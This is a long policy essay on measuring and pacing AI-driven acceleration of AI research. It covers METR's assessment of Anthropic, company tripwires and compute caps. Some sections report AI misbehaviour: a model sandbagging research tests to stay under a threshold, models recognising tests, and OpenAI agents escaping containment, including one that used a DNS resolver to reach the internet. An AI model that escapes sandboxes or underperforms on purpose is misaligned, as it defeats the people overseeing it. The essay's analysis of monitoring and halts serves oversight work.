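| Share of code written by AI | AI has taken over much of the engineering | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Share of research work that AI completes on its own | People are handing over whole tasks | How much those tasks matter |
| Agent use per researcher | Researchers find agents worth running | How much of the agents' output anyone needs |
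| Length of tasks that AI can finish | AI could take on bigger pieces of research | Whether it copes with vaguely defined work |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Software is improving faster | Whether AI, more staff or more compute caused it |
| Slope of a capability index | Models are improving faster overall | The cause, and whether the speed-up will continue |

### Activity and productivity

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on activity. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. Chan and colleagues also cite a newer Anthropic measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The newer measure is more informative because it covers whole pieces of work, but Anthropic decides what counts as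 a piece of work and how much supervision is "high-level".

Counts of agent use are a less direct measure of whether AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI reports using agents that run code to train, evaluate and secure its future models. But an agent that spends all day on a dead end adds as much to a count of agent workdays as one that finds a better training method.

The share of code written by AI can also rise without any gain in research, if AI only replaces people's typing. The total amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, modelled what this implies about "uplift", the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total useful output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the uplift from coding agents is above 2 in all of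 Kwa's models. For example, if coding and the rest of the job carried equal weight, eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the output (the square root of eight).

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that productivity would increase by less than a factor of two even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort.

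Surveying researchers does not settle whether AI is speeding up its own development. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gains in the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who makes three charts in the time that one used to take has not done three times as much useful work if one chart was enough. People may also misjudge their speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. METR could not finish a follow-up, partly because developers would no longer work without AI, even in a control group. Controlled trials in general get harder to run as people come to depend on AI. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that the abandoned follow-up is not evidence of a speed-up,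 though some posts presented it as evidence.

Even an accurate productivity figure would not give the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

- Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If only the software side speeds up, it must go about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
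- Better software requires both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But other estimates of the uplift needed to double progress are very different. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times, and the AI Futures Project's model gives around eight. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40 times. A measured uplift of ten would mean that AI progress had more than doubled by Redwood's estimate, but was still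 well short of doubling by Anthropic's.

### Task length and efficiency

METR's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It is useful for forecasting because it has risen fairly steadily. However, the best models are becoming too capable for the test to measure. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. By November, METR researchers were reporting that abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

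Test tasks are also tidier than real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a time horizon of several weeks could take over several weeks of a researcher's job. AI could still speed up its own development, because it can save researchers a great deal of time on short tasks.

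Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what drives the feedback loop. One way to measure it is to track how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A steady fall would show only that software was still improving. An accelerating fall would be a warning, but outsiders would also need to know how many researchers and how much experimental compute the company had used to achieve it.

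### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

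The main measure in the public version is Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. If so, the past year brought about two years of progress at the old pace. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

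The estimate varies with the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The estimate also depends on when the speed-up is assumed to have started. In Anthropic's own calculations from the spring, cited in an earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or by a factor of 1.86, if the trend changed with the model Claude Opus 4.5. If it changed one model later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points, or by a factor of 4.28. Nearly all of these analyses show some speed-up, so it is clearer that progress at Anthropic has accelerated than by how much. But most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

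Across the industry, the clearest acceleration came earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time of the first "reasoning models", which companies train to work through problems at length before answering. Few people would attribute the speedup to AI doing AI research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough at it.

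Public models since then give a much weaker signal than Anthropic's internal ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results from public models alone could be explained by one jump with the Mythos model and otherwise unchanged progress. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and makes that explanation hard to defend. The indices may also emphasise different things. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, would watch Anthropic's index most closely because he thinks skill at extended, independent coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

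### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, suggests another explanation. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Each company has had only one doubling. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, the frontier might now be moving four times as fast as before 2024.

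This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is the main reason progress is still fast, but METR has not published its reasons for that judgement.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has helped but thinks METR gives it too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

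$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or automated, and $C$ is compute for research. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the growth in progress, measured in logarithms. After allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this, because the compute that trains a finished model is different from the compute that researchers use for experiments.

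This dispute is partly about how to count causes. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the speed-up. But how much each cause contributed matters for choosing a hedge, because the more the speed-up depends on research compute, the more a limit on that compute would reduce it.

### Why outsiders cannot check the figures

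Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

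This is much better than the usual practice, in which a company chooses a measure, collects the data and publishes the result. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can check how it counted AI-written code or decided that a task was autonomous. METR (2026) found in May that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

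A company can also have incentives to report both faster and slower progress. Fast progress attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But fast progress can also trigger a company's own safety commitments, and Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). That version's central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that progress might plausibly have passed the factor of 2 overall.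 METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

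### Why better data may not settle the argument

People could still disagree even with full access to every company's records. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the participants thought automation might unfold.

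- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and the gain in productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. Each advance helps to remove the next bottleneck.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** Named after a rule in computing, this is the case in which some tasks resist automation and hold back the whole process, however fast the others become.
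- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. It may be very fast, but people remain central.

These possibilities could look much the same for a long time. If AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict that the models will soon catch up. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous, because AI may have taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

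Anthropic's apparent doubling of pace is compatible with all four. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. A doubling of pace without a compute shortage counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, though compute could still run short later. Some of the speed-up may also have come from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Davidson sees this as a sign that each unit of research effort yields more progress than he had thought, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

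The shape of the line on a capability index would help to distinguish a one-off doubling in the pace of progress, which makes the line steeper but leaves it straight, from an explosion, which would bend it upwards. But a bend takes time to recognise in noisy data. METR's interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 after about a year of faster progress. If progress became ten times as fast, a year of measurement would cover what used to be a decade of progress. More frequent models would supply data sooner, but mostly to the companies that had them.

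Toner and colleagues suggest tracking which levels of research work AI can do, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. AI may show progress on strategy only shortly before full automation, so they recommend watching how quickly it moves from each level to the next. They know of no benchmarks for the two highest levels. Evidence from inside companies is more realistic than benchmark results but tends to come later. For example, a company might stop hiring junior engineers only after AI had taken over their work.

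Governments should therefore expect more ambiguous warnings than clear ones. In the worked example, false alarms do little harm compared with a missed warning, so acting on incomplete evidence can make sense. But someone has to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough.

### What companies must report

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report standard figures to governments and independent auditors. Some of these figures would help estimate how likely an explosion is. They include how companies divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, and how far data, training time and hard-to-automate tasks slow progress. The spending figures would help test Tadepalli's argument and improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort.

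Other figures would help detect the start of an explosion, such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report on human control: how they decide to widen a model's internal use, where AI influences important research decisions, who oversees it, and what incidents occur.

Existing law covers only part of this. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. They must also regularly send summaries of any assessments of those internal risks to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to have safety plans. Companies may sign the European Union's code of practice to show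 that they comply with its AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider when assessing risk.

Chan and colleagues find that these frameworks either cover internal research inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report. A regulator might therefore learn that a company considered its internal use of AI safe, but not whether AI did 26% of its research or 90%.

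## Setting tripwires and the responses they trigger

Figures on research automation are useful only if someone acts on them, and a company in a race always has a reason to wait for one more measurement. A tripwire commits the people in charge to a response in advance, while the danger is still hypothetical and they give up little by agreeing.

### The parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire has seven parts. The table lists them for a real rule from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which covers AI models that break through security barriers, and for an invented rule about the pace of research.

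| Part | OpenAI's alert rule | Invented rule on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Automated monitoring of a model's actions and reasoning | An auditor's monthly estimate of the pace of software progress |
| Threshold | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | 1.5 times last year's pace |
| Safety margin | An alert counts as real until staff show that it is false | The company expects danger at 2 times last year's pace |
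| Response | Pause the activity | Move half the compute for capability research to safety research |
| Who decides | The safety, security and research teams | The auditor, with no veto for the company |
| Deadline | 30 minutes | 14 days |
| Condition for resuming | Not part of the rule | Three estimates in a row below 1.5, or a safety case that the auditor accepts |

The last two rows are easy to forget, because a threshold and a response already look like a complete promise. With no deadline, staff can debate for weeks whether the alarm was real. If nobody has set conditions for resuming, work may restart once attention fades, and developers who fear an endless halt will resist admitting that they have reached the threshold.

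Who decides whether to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. So the people who decide how to respond to an alarm are also responsible for the company's success. An outsider would not have that conflict, but the US government has shown little interest in the job. In September, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

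### From if-then commitments to pacing

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must put certain protections in place and delay releasing, or even developing, the model until it has done so. One example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same commitment, because the sceptic will have to do little beyond testing unless the prediction is wrong.

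Many developers have adopted this approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

IFP's proposed definition of pacing keeps Karnofsky's pairing of a condition with a response but changes both. The condition is that a company is carrying out a certain kind of automated research above a set threshold, rather than that a model has a certain capability. The response is to move chips and staff to other work, whereas Karnofsky would hold back a model until its protections were ready. Like Karnofsky, IFP hopes that people who disagree about how much acceleration is possible can still agree on what to do if it happens.

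The change makes monitoring harder, because someone has to watch an activity continuously, whereas a developer can test a finished model for a capability at a convenient time. IFP also leaves open which activities should count, for example all research above a certain speed or only research aimed at particular abilities, and how long officials would have to decide. They may not have long, given the forecasts IFP cites. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks by 2032.

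### Three companies' thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for accelerating the research and for fully automating it.

| Company and version | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
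| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams; for AI research, two years of earlier progress in one | A public risk report that argues why the remaining risk is acceptable |
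| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Still stronger security, and the same safety case |

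Under these thresholds, the three companies would judge the same speed-up differently. Suppose METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, held at all three. Anthropic would be within measurement error of its threshold. OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed-up that its Critical threshold requires, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 1.9 was "substantial".

OpenAI's fivefold figure is also slow to confirm. Four months at five times the old pace would bring 20 months of progress, so a developer who waited for confirmation would be deciding whether to halt long after the acceleration began. OpenAI treats this figure as a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent as the leading one, but it has not defined "superhuman" numerically.

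In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has not declared the Critical threshold for self-improvement crossed. In February, it reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, then its newest coding model, was still below the High threshold for self-improvement. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below both of its research thresholds in November 2025. Anthropic has not declared a crossing either, though its August risk report came close.

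The wording has changed repeatedly:

- **OpenAI** gave an example of Critical research ability in December 2023: a model that could find and confirm a twofold gain in computing efficiency on its own. In 2025 it replaced this with the sustained fivefold speed-up, which would come much later.
- **Google DeepMind** started in May 2024 with a threefold acceleration of algorithmic progress. It lowered the figure to about twofold in February 2025 and removed the number that September.
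- **Anthropic** had a threshold in October 2024 for AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher", as well as one for doubling the pace of progress. In 2026 it dropped the entry-level researcher and kept the doubling.

Google DeepMind's latest change to its tripwires left outsiders with less to check, and OpenAI's means that its tripwire would trigger closer to the point of danger. Developers did have reasons to revise their tripwires, since they have learned a lot about AI research since 2023 and some of their early examples were poor. For instance, a clever system might find a twofold efficiency gain once by luck.

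### Routine work and dangerous configurations

All these thresholds concern how capable a model is or how fast research is going. Jackson (2026), in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead asks how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* of the Institute for Security and Technology, where Jackson works, describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on what it should look like.

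A configuration can cover everything around a model, including what it may change, what it may run without approval, and who checks the result. The same coding model could speed up a data-processing script that an engineer then reviews, or it could choose the training method for its own successor, run the training and grade the outcome. A capability test would give the same result in both cases because the model's abilities are identical.

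A tripwire could instead go off when a model both alters its successor's training and helps judge whether that successor is safe. Auditors could check this from access permissions and approval records, which is easier than estimating the pace of progress. But routine work can turn into the dangerous kind by small steps. An engineer who approves a hundred AI-written changes an hour is formally in charge but hardly reviewing anything, so the rule would also need to define review.

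### How early the alarm has to go off

A tripwire has to leave enough time for its response. Suppose an indicator doubles every four months, danger begins at eight times today's level, and the response takes five months to have its full effect. Eight times is three doublings, so danger is 12 months away and the alarm must go off after seven. The indicator will then be at $2^{7/4}$, or about 3.4 times today's level, and that is the highest the threshold can be. In general,

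$$W = D \times 2^{-L/T},$$

where $W$ is the threshold, $D$ is the level at which danger begins, $L$ is the time the response takes and $T$ is the doubling time.

If the indicator doubles every two months, it will reach the dangerous level in only six months. The alarm must go off after one month, when the indicator is at about 1.4 times today's level.

A threshold that suits slow growth can therefore set off the alarm far too late when growth speeds up. Suppose the company leaves its threshold at 3.4 and the doubling time falls to two months. The alarm goes off after three and a half months, which leaves two and a half months for a five-month response. If growth continues until the response takes effect, the indicator reaches 19 times today's level.

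Delays in measurement also use up time. If the company calculates an indicator only every three months, a crossing can go unnoticed for almost that long, so a five-month response can effectively take almost eight. The table shows the highest workable threshold, as a multiple of today's level, if danger begins at eight times that level. Seven months is roughly the doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, according to IFP.

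| Doubling time | 1-month response | 5-month response | 5-month response plus 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7.2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 months | 5.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.5 means that the alarm should have gone off two months ago.

The formula also assumes a steady doubling time, whereas an intelligence explosion would shorten it. If each doubling took 76% as long as the one before, as in Chan and colleagues' projection for software, an indicator whose first doubling took four months would reach the danger level in a little over nine months. Leaving five months for a response would then require a threshold of just over 2 instead of 3.4.

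The first column is the most useful. When growth is fast, cutting the response time from five months to one raises the workable threshold from 1.4 to 5.7, so the company can wait for much stronger evidence before it acts. This is a practical reason to draft the orders, install the controls and rehearse the response early.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Nobody knows exactly where danger begins, so a lower threshold catches more of the bad cases but also goes off in more of the harmless ones. The earlier worked example can put a price on this. With a 2% chance of disaster, a warning rate of $w$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the net gain from readiness is

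$$9.84w - 7.84f - 1.$$

Here are three possible thresholds, with invented rates.

| Threshold | Bad cases with a warning | Harmless cases with an alarm | Net gain at 2% odds | Net gain at 4% odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times today's level | 90% | 40% | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| 3.4 times | 70% | 10% | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| 6.7 times | 30% | 2% | 1.8 | 4.8 |

At 2% odds, the middle threshold is best, though the lowest is nearly as good. At those odds, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if it catches at least 0.8 percentage points more of the bad cases for each extra percentage point of harmless cases it disturbs. At 4% odds, 0.4 points are enough, and the lowest threshold is best. People who disagree about the odds will therefore disagree about the threshold, even if they accept the same tripwire in principle.

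The calculation leaves out how repeated false alarms affect the people who have to respond. Staff who have stopped work for three false alarms will be slow to stop for a fourth. Using two thresholds can ease this problem. The lower one could require only weekly measurements and a meeting with the auditor, and the higher one could require a halt. A false alarm at the lower threshold would then disrupt little work, and the meeting would give everyone time to prepare.

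### How tripwires fail

The people who set a threshold can loosen it when they get close. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It then dropped the promise, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* likewise allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the basis of its approach to severe risks. By August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

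Revising a policy can also strengthen it. OpenAI's changes in August made its rules on monitoring and isolation stricter, and a company that could never revise a threshold would be stuck with its early mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be for a looser threshold to take effect six months after the company announces it, with the old one in force until then. This would let developers correct bad thresholds while preventing them from loosening a threshold as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

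Vague wording causes a related problem, because a company can decide what "substantially" means after it has seen the result. Numbers help, but most developers avoid them. METR found that xAI and Magic were unusual in relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Even a numerical limit can be inconclusive if the estimate is uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, for example, is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's limit of 2. A rule therefore has to specify whether an uncertain result counts as crossing the threshold. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic sensibly committed to writing the risk reports required by its entry-level-researcher threshold for all its more capable models, whether or not they had clearly crossed it.

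Tripwires are less reliable when models can recognise tests. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. The suspicion may not change their behaviour, but it makes good results weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. With a self-improvement threshold, a model could deliberately do badly on research tasks to keep its score below the limit.

Measures of real research output are harder to fool in this way, because a model that held back at work would also slow the research down. But they show an acceleration only after it has begun. A developer needs both kinds of measure, and should worry if a model does much better at work than in tests.

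Tests can also miss problems even when no model is hiding them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, OpenAI's staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

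Finally, a company may be unable to carry out its promised response. It might have no list of the jobs running on its computers, or no way to stop them all at once. OpenAI found a weakness of this kind in September.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its most advanced work in the summer of 2026, and again in the autumn. On 18 August, the company described two triggers for the summer halt: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

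OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates this suspension to late July. The largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI made its announcement.

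Before work resumed, OpenAI strengthened the sandboxes in which models run code and began redesigning its networks so that a single compromised service would not open a path to the internet. It also extended its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. This adds about 20% to the compute that the monitored models use. OpenAI acknowledged that the security work was very costly and delayed its research.

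These measures did not prevent a breach on 20 September. An agent in training, working on a search task without internet access, found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That is far longer than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's August rule, which appears to have been written for this kind of breach.

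OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running further simulated attacks, Kahn reports. It also added two independent layers of network blocking, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI did not resume training the model that had got out, and planned a new training run with better alignment.

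OpenAI has also built a central halt system, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system connects all the research jobs in which models produce output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too. The halt acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher having written an off switch into a program. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35-second delay to stored copies of the permissions that let a model run, and reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

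Control Room would have saved most of the two and a half hours on 20 September if someone had decided to stop. It would not have shortened the 15 minutes before the alert, and it does not help with behaviour that the monitors miss. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so no one has to make that decision in the clearest cases.

Only parts of this response were strictly tripwires. OpenAI had fixed its cybersecurity threshold and its 30-minute rule in advance, but it appears to have decided on the wider halts after the event. Condon says the company expects to "hit pause" again. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September halt, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would reverse the default,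 so that work stopped unless somebody made the case for continuing.

Both halts followed indisputable break-outs, and the September halt lasted 11 days. A tripwire on the pace of research would require a company to stop or redirect its work when nothing had visibly gone wrong, probably during the most productive months in its history. No leading developer is known to have done that.

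## Limiting how fast AI can be used to improve AI

If a tripwire on the pace of research went off, the company would need some way to slow the research down. Most current proposals are for pacing the research rather than stopping it completely. In mid-November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Opponents could therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they didn't want, and supporters could claim benefits that would never appear. Several proposals are now specific enough to compare, and a bill before the California legislature contains two of them.

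### Where each brake acts

In the feedback loop, a model does research that improves the next model. Ways to slow this loop include withholding the compute that the research needs, keeping the newest model from doing research, and delaying the next model's training.

| Brake | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All work that makes frontier models more capable | All compute goes to serving customers |
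| Compute cap | Compute for capability research | At most 15% of the company's total |
| Minimum shares | The same, by reserving compute for other uses | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in research | 60 to 90 days |
| Freeze | Use in research of any model above a set capability | Nothing more capable than today's best model |
| Delayed training run | The start of the next model's training | Six weeks |

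A full pause is the easiest limit to enforce. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could make companies use all their compute to run models for customers, as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. A pause can also be narrower. Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company might stop only its frontier training runs, or its small-scale capability research as well.

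The minimum shares in the table would leave at most 5% of compute for capability research. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge which projects are really about safety. A company would be reluctant to publish a valuable capability advance, and outsiders could spot blatant cheating. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares.

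Waiting periods and freezes restrict which models may be used for AI research. Under a waiting period, each new model becomes available for research after a set time, while a freeze keeps the same limit until someone raises it. Lifland and colleagues' best guess is that companies should do research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay the point at which the models doing the research are capable enough to sabotage it or to train their successors to share their aims.

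### The arithmetic of a cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for a cap. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

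Going from 64% to 15% removes more than three quarters of the compute for capability research, but the research would probably not slow down by that much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the pace of progress as

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $F$ is capability, $K$ is the company's total compute and $x$ is the share that goes to capability research. The function $\phi(F)$ is the research productivity of a model with capability $F$, so it contains the feedback loop. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, which means that progress goes with the square root of compute. The cap then reduces the pace to

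$$\sqrt{15/64} \approx 0.48$$

of what it was, or roughly half.

The exponent of one half is an assumption. Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's acceleration gives compute a weight of 0.45, which would leave the pace at 52%. The true exponent could also be well above one half, because a cap limits compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs at once.

Halving the pace does not double the time to a given capability, because the company keeps buying chips. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. Putting a cut from 64% to 15% into Gan's equation at the start of that stretch gives these results:

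| Exponent | Pace just after the cut | Length of the 18-month stretch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 24 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 48% | 27 months | 9 months |
| 0.75 | 34% | 29 months | 11 months |
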